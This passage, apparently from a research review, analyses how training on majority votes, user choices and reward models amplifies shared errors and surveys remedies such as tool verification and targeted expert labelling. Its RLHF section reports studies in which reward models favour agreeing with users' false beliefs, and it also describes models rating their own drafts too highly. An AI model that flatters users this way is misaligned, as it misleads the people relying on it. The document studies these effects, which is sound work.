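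where p is the answer's share of the data in one round and p′ is its share in the next. The fraction m of the new data comes from the loop, and the rest comes from outside, where the answer's share is p_ref. H is the factor by which selection or training multiplies the answer's share. If all the data come from the loop, so that m is 1, the share grows when H is above 1, holds when H is 1 and shrinks when H is below 1.

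### When a small lead grows

With only two answers, H is above 1 for the one with the higher reward. Suppose 55% of the original documents give a wrong answer and 45% give the right one. The reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's frequency, with a slope b of 0.5, so the gap between the two rewards is half the logarithm of the ratio of the answers' frequencies. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward. The table shows the wrong answer's share of the data under three ways of building the next round.

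| Data for the next round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 82% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| All earlier data plus an equal-sized batch of new output each round | 60% | 63% | 100%, but very slowly |
| Half original data, half new output | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Keeping the original data in the training set slows the growth of the bias, and keeping them at a fixed share of the set stops it. Neither corrects the error, because the original data contain it too. In the last row, even a model that began by giving the right answer 90% of the time would end up producing data in which the wrong answer made up 60%.

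The starting point matters more when the loop supplies most of the data. If only a tenth of each round is original, the wrong answer rises from 55% to about 94%, but a model that starts at 90% correct stays above 90%. In this example, the starting point can't affect the final result if m(1 + b) is below 1, which means the loop supplies less than two thirds of the data.

A small advantage for the right answer can also reverse the process. If being correct adds 0.1 to the right answer's reward and all the data come from the loop, a wrong answer at 55% earns almost exactly as much as the right one, so its lead holds. Its lead grows at 60% and shrinks at 52%.

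Wei and colleagues study a more complicated loop, in which a model offers users several outputs, the users pick one, and the next model trains on their picks. Users also come to like what they see often. When training uses only these picks, the system can settle on any single output, and an output with a large enough initial advantage comes to dominate. With enough outside reference data, the system reaches the same final outcome wherever it starts.

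The proof of the takeover applies only if one output already makes up more than three quarters of what the model produces and users' preferences already lie close to it. The experiments tested the theory on images and news text, where an output can be common or rare but isn't a right or wrong answer to a question.

### Songs with visible download counts

The best evidence of such a loop among people comes from Music Lab, an online music market. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

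The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In the first experiment (7,149 participants), the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second (7,192 participants), people in the worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

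In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, but sorting the list also moved popular songs to a better position on the screen, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the counts and how much from the order.

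Salganik and colleagues used a song's share of downloads in the independent group to measure its quality. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Choosing between songs has no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far popularity moved from what people chose on their own. That is close to the definition of popularity bias, but the experiment didn't test whether a false belief spreads.

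Inequality rose at first but was fairly stable by the time each world had about 700 participants, and Salganik and colleagues doubt that more people would have changed the results much. We would expect this if each new listener brings some independent taste, as each new class of students brings its own habits.

### Recommender systems that learn from their own recommendations

Recommender systems choose what people see and then learn from what people pick, so their outputs automatically shape the next round's data. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes how online shoppers pay more attention to items near the top of a list, which makes the data favour whichever model ranked them. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites a finding by Jadidinejad and colleagues that a new model trained on users' feedback strongly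 resembled the model that had been running when the feedback was collected.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares a system trained once with a system retrained every round, which is almost exactly the difference between a biased estimate and a feedback loop. The simulation had 100 users, each with a fixed true utility for every item. On average, users knew roughly 98% of that utility, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the item in first place only if it seemed about 6.3 times as good.

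When the system was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have been under ideal recommendations, but the difference then faded. With retraining, the difference kept growing, without a matching gain in utility. Users who did worse under the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained systems started after 10 rounds instead of 50 and so ran for longer. The paper also gives the simulation's length as 1,000 rounds in one place, but its training schedule adds up to 100. *T-RECS* (2021), a later reconstruction, uses 100.

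In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds with three recommendation algorithms, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Under all three algorithms, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, while the share of films recommended to at least one user fell. The profiles of female users, who were a minority, moved further from their original tastes than those of male users.

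Their explanation is simple. If the data contain D ratings and users add K more, and the recommended films are more popular than the existing data by θ, then the average popularity of the data rises by

Kθ / (D + K).

When D is a million and each user adds one rating, the data move only about 0.6% of the way towards the recommendations in a round. Old data therefore slow the change, as in the second row of the earlier table. However, the formula assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the data behind them. The simulated users also chose films only by their position in the list, so they could not reject a bad recommendation. The study measured popularity and diversity but had no independent measure of whether a film suited a user.

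*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a less negative result, at least for the recommender, from a field experiment on a short-video platform. During a campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, the platform gave the campaign's videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

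Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them such videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate, and the error persisted. The campaign was temporary and came from outside this loop, but it supplied enough evidence to correct the estimate, and later recommendations contained more related videos.

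The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. The researchers infer the recommender's update from what users saw and did, and part of the effect could come from a lasting change in users' own habits. The recommender may also get better at estimating what keeps people watching at 3 a.m. without getting better at estimating what is good for them.

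### Language models trained on generated text

A model that copies its training text perfectly should keep every answer's share the same on average, so H is 1. Rare answers can still disappear by chance. If 1% of documents on a question give a certain answer and the next round contains 100 generated documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them will give it. Once the answer is gone, later models trained only on generated text have no examples to relearn it from.

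Over enough rounds, this drift leaves only one answer. If a myth begins with 70% of the documents and the truth with 30%, the myth has a 70% chance of being the one that remains, even though nothing rewards it for being common. With 1,000 documents per round, reaching a single answer would take about 1,200 rounds on average, so drift hardly matters for a popular topic. With 20 documents per round, it would take about 24 rounds.

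In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly trained language models on generated logic expressions, which a computer can check, and measured correctness and diversity separately. The output remained correct but became less varied, at a rate that depended on how much of the training data was generated. Adding fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it.

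This result suggests that losing diversity doesn't necessarily mean losing accuracy. If most expressions are correct at the start, the rare ones that disappear may be mistakes or unusual expressions that are just as correct. The experiment doesn't show what happens when most of the original data share an error, in which case the rare content at risk would include the right answer.

A similar loop can run without retraining. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied six language models that criticised and then revised their own output on tasks including translation and mathematics. The revisions became more fluent and easier to understand, but the models also increasingly favoured their own output. A model that scores its own drafts can therefore give them higher scores without making them more accurate.

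### How a small tilt in ratings becomes a larger one

In the examples so far, the reward has come from counts or users' choices. Most language models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on graded pairs of answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this process can magnify a small bias in the grades. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

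Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 55% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of log(55/45), or about 0.2. As in the calculation for majority votes, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of training. If the raters' preference stays at 55%, the model agrees 34% of the time at a strength of 1, 54% at 5 and 76% at 10.

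For a model with many possible responses, the exact change is

new share − old share = p(1 − p)(E₁ − E₀) / Z,

where p is the share of responses that agree. E₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing responses, E₀ is the same average among correcting ones, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement increases if and only if E₁ is larger than E₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that the change is tiny if the model almost never agrees with the belief in the first place.

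Weak training increases agreement only if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections, even if they win most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.1 lower than that of a correction, so very weak training reduces agreement. Stronger training concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, so the bad response hardly matters. At a strength of 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 37%.

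Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreeing with users over correcting them. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with the reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

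They then had a separate model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. On prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, choosing from more responses made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user. On the other prompts, it made the answer more likely to correct the user. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it measures correctness directly. However, the two sets of responses came from different instructions, so the reward models may have scored the agreeing ones higher for their warmer tone as well as for the agreement itself.

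These reward models learned from labelled comparisons, and the experiment covered a single round of selection. It therefore resembles learning from ungraded transcripts only in mechanism, since in both cases training can turn a modest difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

The two kinds of reward also behave differently over several rounds. If the raters' preference stays at 55%, the reward gap stays the same, so five rounds at a strength of 1 have the same effect as one round at a strength of 5. With a reward based on counts, the gap widens as an answer becomes more common, so the answer's growth speeds up. Biased raters can also make a minority error more common, as in the example that starts at 30%, whereas a reward based only on counts would make that error less common because the correction is the majority answer.

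### Observed and inferred links

For a popular error to grow through ungraded transcripts, it has to pass through four links. The table gives the closest evidence for each.

| Link | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts to reward | A reward based on the probability of video frames favoured a robot arm that stood still | The common behaviour wasn't a mistake |
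| Reward to new model | Majority voting and confidence rewards usually strengthened a model's first answer, and Shapira and colleagues found that selection followed the reward's tilt | Neither result used a reward learned from ungraded human transcripts |
| New model to new records | Salganik and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found that what people saw changed what they chose | Songs and videos have no correct answer |
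| New records to next model | Briesch and colleagues found a loss of diversity in models trained on generated data | The output stayed correct, and the test didn't start from a popular error |

The third link is probably the weakest for conversations with language models. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which writing with a language model changed the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text, and in which a biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions. A model's errors could therefore plausibly reach later transcripts. But users also object to answers and run code that fails, and both would add evidence against the error to the next round's data.

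When a model trains on its own majority votes, its outputs become its next training data, and this loop can end in collapse. But the loop includes no people, so it can't show how their replies would speed up or slow down an error.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, by Wang, Cai and colleagues, comes closer to the full process. It studies retraining in which the deployed model also affects which data users supply next. In its example, a model serves one group of users badly, so the group asks fewer questions and the next model has less data about it. The error could then persist because the people most likely to expose it have left, even if none of the remaining users have adopted it.

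The claim that a false answer would gain ground through all four links is therefore an inference from separate results. How fast it would spread is even less certain, because that depends on m, the share of new transcripts that earlier models have shaped, and none of these experiments measured m in real chat logs.

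## What reduces the bias without labelling everything?

Counting more people or more samples doesn't remove a shared error, so a remedy has to use information that the counts leave out. The remedy that takes the least effort is to ask the same people one more question. Others need several different models, a way to run code, or an expert to answer some of the questions.

### Asking what other people will answer

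In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each respondent to answer a question and estimate how many others will give each answer. Their method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that more people give than respondents predicted. Suppose the correct answer is "no", but 65% of respondents say "yes", and respondents predicted on average that 75% would. "No" gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method correctly picks "no".

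To see why this can work, suppose everybody knows that 90% of people would say "yes" if that were correct, and that 65% would still say it if it were wrong. Nobody is certain which answer is correct, so everyone predicts a share of "yes" answers between 65% and 90%. The actual share is 65% if "no" is correct, which is lower than predicted, and 90% if "yes" is correct, which is higher. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Prelec and colleagues showed that the rule always finds the right answer when there are infinitely many respondents of the same kind.

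The rule fails when the people who know the right answer don't realise how common the mistake is. Suppose 65% of people wrongly answer "yes" and expect 80% to do so, while the 35% who are right expect only 20% to answer "yes". The average prediction is then 59%, so "yes" is more common than predicted and the rule picks the mistake. The rule also can't be used on most existing records, because student logs and chat transcripts contain no predictions.

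Ai and colleagues adapt the rule to a group of language models by calculating the predictions instead of asking for them. They use many earlier questions to estimate how often one model gives each answer, given another model's answer. They shuffle the options first so that the labels "A" and "B" have no meaning. They prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under this version of the rule. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds.

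The way they calculate the predictions may matter more. Suppose there are two options, and any two models agree on 58% of questions. If 65% of the models give the same wrong answer, its predicted share is 0.65 × 0.58 + 0.35 × 0.42, or about 52%. Its actual share is higher than that, so the rule picks it. If the models are interchangeable and sometimes disagree, the predicted share is always closer to 50% than the actual share, so the rule always picks the majority answer. A person can recognise that a particular question is misleading, but agreement rates averaged over all questions don't contain that information. A fairer test would ask each model to predict how the others will answer each question.

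### Giving better contributors more weight

Another option is to count some contributors' votes more than others'. Ai and colleagues prove that the best weight for a contributor with accuracy x, on questions with K options, is

w = log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)],

as long as the contributors' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six. A model that only guesses gets a weight of 0. If all the contributors are equally accurate, as repeated samples from one model are, the formula reduces to a simple majority vote.

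The formula needs each contributor's accuracy, which normally requires gold labels. Ai and colleagues avoid the need for labels by estimating accuracy from how often the models agree with one another. They report that this beat majority voting on two public benchmarks and on data from a maternal health programme. Piech and colleagues' ability model, tested on the Hour of Code puzzles, also inferred ability without labels and did better than a simple count.

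Both approaches can backfire when most contributors share an error. Suppose five models answer yes/no questions, and 40% of the questions involve a misconception that three of the models hold. Those three are right 60% of the time, while the other two are always right. On average, each mistaken model agrees with the other four models 80% of the time, compared with 70% for each correct model. A method that infers ability from agreement would therefore give the mistaken models larger weights.

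Knowing each model's true accuracy would fix this example, but it isn't always enough. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. Their weights add up to 2.54, so they outvote a model that is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20, even though their three votes contain no more information than one.

### Pooling different models

Pooling models from several companies might provide independent votes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how independent such votes are. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

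When two models on Helm both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where questions usually have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

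Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more alike.

The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would often choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors. But the reason models choose the same wrong answer hardly matters for a vote, because that answer still gets their votes.

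A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra voters. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then N voters reduce random variation only as much as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent voters would. With a correlation of 0.3, ten models are worth about 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 3.3. The agreement rates on the leaderboards aren't correlations of this kind, so they can't be put straight into the formula, but they suggest that adding a tenth model to a pool will often achieve little.

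### Checking answers by running code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses program outputs to correct the votes that a model trains on, since a program's output doesn't depend on how many samples gave an answer. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and a second language model, the verifier, writes a short Python program for each solution. Its instructions are to work from the original problem and treat the solution only as a hint. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one.

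When a mistake is very popular, the check has to reject nearly every copy of it for the right answer to win. Suppose 40 of the 64 solutions share a wrong answer, 12 are right, and the rest are scattered. Each solution gets one vote, or five if the check confirms it. If the check confirms 10 of the 12 right solutions and 2 of the 40 wrong ones, the right answer wins by 52 votes to 48. If it confirms 4 of the wrong ones instead, the wrong answer wins by 56 to 52.

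Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions with a false majority rises sharply with difficulty, and that checking also helps more on harder questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for plain majority voting. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. Within MATH-500, the gain was 0.2 percentage points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest.

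Many of these differences are within the variation between repeated evaluations, and 5 points on AIME is only one or two of its 30 questions. But the method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

Running the code accounts for only part of the improvement. When the same verifier judged solutions without running code, accuracy on AIME was 18.3%, about halfway between the other two results. A bonus of five votes worked better than two or ten, and better than ignoring every unconfirmed solution.

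The method did worse than plain voting when the verifier was too weak. With a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, a similarly small model averaged 14.3% over the three tests, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. The verifier often copied the answer from the solution and wrote a program that only printed it, so a popular wrong answer passed the check.

A stronger verifier can still misread the problem in the same way as the solver. If both take "positive integers" to include zero, the verifier's program will include zero in its count and confirm the wrong answer. The check is therefore better at catching slips in calculation than mistakes in setting up the problem. It also works only on problems that a program can solve. Liao and colleagues extended it to logic puzzles by using a formal logic solver, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

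### Buying labels where they matter most

When no program can check the answers, experts can still label some of them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which questions are worth labelling. Their rule favours questions where the gold label would change the training update most.

For each sampled answer, training calculates an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation. The researchers calculate the advantages once with the majority answer as the label and once with the gold label. The distance between the two sets is the corrective advantage gap,

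gap = √Σ(A_gold − A_vote)²,

where the sum runs over the sampled answers. The table gives the gap for some possible sets of eight answers.

| The eight answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| The most common answer is right | 0 |
| Five share a wrong answer and three are right | 5.66 |
| Five share a wrong answer, one is right and two are wrong in other ways | 4.88 |
| Five share a wrong answer and none is right | 2.83 |
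| All eight share a wrong answer | 0 |

The rule assigns labels mainly to cases where the majority answer is wrong but some of the model's samples are right. It never assigns a label where every sample makes the same mistake. This is reasonable for a single update, since the model can't learn from a right answer that it never gives, but it leaves the model's most consistent errors uncorrected.

The researchers' method, CARE, estimates the gap because calculating it requires the gold label. A small classifier first estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and how the votes are split. Training keeps the majority labels that look most reliable (10% or 25% of the questions, depending on the model) and gives less weight to the less certain ones. A second classifier estimates the gap for the remaining questions.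 The top 20% of the batch get gold labels, and training ignores the rest.

Wang, Lu and colleagues trained four models on DAPO and tested them on six other sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Model | Before training | Majority votes only | 20% random labels, votes for the rest | CARE with 20% labels | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
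| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit, whereas CARE worked nearly as well as full labelling for three of the four models. The differences were larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 12.4% on these before training, 10.5% with randomly chosen problems labelled, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with all problems labelled.

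We can't credit the whole difference to the choice of questions, because CARE also discards doubtful votes, while the random version keeps them. Discarding them seems to matter a lot. When the researchers chose questions by the true gap but kept the majority votes for all the others, the 4B model scored 35.0% and the 8B model 39.5%. CARE did better, even though it only estimated the gaps. The random version also improved when it trained only on its labelled fifth. The choice of questions still seems to help, since CARE did worse when it picked questions for labelling at random from those with doubtful votes.

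Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes do little damage, but they reported test scores for the first 20 steps of training, while these runs lasted about 540. In the longer runs, the votes became less and less accurate before the model's own scores dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed only the wrong votes, which is good evidence that those votes caused the collapse.

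The 20% budget applies to each batch, and training passed through the problems twice, so experts might have to answer up to 40% of the problems if the second pass selected different ones. The smallest model needed a budget of 40% per batch to match full labelling. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much a much stronger model would gain.

### Rewarding novelty and penalising overconfidence

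Some methods change the reward without adding any information about which answers are right. EVOL-RL, from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for solutions that differ from the others. The added reward is meant to prevent the loss of variety that comes with training on votes.

To test this, the researchers tracked how often the majority answer among 16 attempts was right on AIME 2025 while the model trained on other problems. With plain majority voting, this accuracy rose early and then mostly levelled off. With the novelty reward, it kept rising and settled at a higher level. The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions, so the method did more than preserve different wordings of the same answers.

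A novelty reward can reduce popularity bias only indirectly, because it can't recognise when the majority is wrong. Suppose matching the majority earns 1 point and novelty earns up to 0.3. If the majority is wrong, a solution with the popular answer earns at least 1 and a correct solution earns at most 0.3, so the update for that question still favours the mistake. Any correction has to come from what the model learns on other questions, and greater variety leaves more correct minority answers for that learning to build on.

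RESTRAIN, another method from 2025, penalises overconfident answers and questions on which the samples agree too little. Wang, Lu and colleagues group it with methods that use the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one. Using the whole distribution can stop training from turning a narrow lead into certainty. But a rule based only on each answer's share of the samples still can't distinguish a false majority from a correct one.

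Penalties and novelty rewards are therefore best seen as ways to slow the loss of variety. This leaves more time for other questions to correct a mistake, but a shared error can still persist.

### Auditing a small sample first

Before choosing a remedy, a developer can estimate how often the majority is wrong by having an expert answer a random sample of questions without seeing the votes, then comparing the expert's answers with the majority's. If the majority is wrong on 30 of 200 questions, the estimated false-majority rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 21%, which is precise enough to distinguish a minor problem from a serious one.

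For student records, the sample should be drawn from distinct programs rather than from all submissions, because a random sample of submissions would contain few of the less common programs where false majorities are concentrated.

A strong language model could replace the expert and save money, but it tends to accept errors that it also makes. Kim and colleagues used leading models from several companies as judges, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An audit that used a model as the expert would therefore miss many of the false majorities it was meant to find.

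The next step is to find out whether the errors have a common cause. Two sets of 200 questions can each have 30 false majorities and still need different treatment. The 30 errors in the first set might have nearly 30 different causes, while 18 of the errors in the second might come from the same false rule in algebra. If only 25 questions in the second set involve that rule, the majority is wrong on 72% of them. The second set is more dangerous for training because larger batches don't cancel related errors.

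An expert can look for such patterns by writing down the cause of each mistake before sorting the mistakes into groups. A developer can find some patterns without an expert by counting how often the same final answer wins on unrelated questions, or by running a second model and measuring how often the two agree when both are wrong. If they usually give the same wrong answer, adding the second model to the vote won't help much.

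The margin of each false majority also helps the developer choose a remedy. More samples may correct some that won by only a few votes, but if most won by a wide margin, the developer needs an outside check. A program can provide one if the mistakes are in calculation. If they come from one false rule, it makes sense to spend the labelling budget on questions that involve that rule.

A small audit will miss rare problems. A misconception that affects 1% of questions has a 13% chance of not appearing at all in a sample of 200, and one or two appearances would be too few for anyone to recognise a pattern. The results also apply only to the model as it was on the day of the audit. Training on votes changes which answers are common, so the same 200 questions are worth rechecking every few hundred steps, which requires no new labels.
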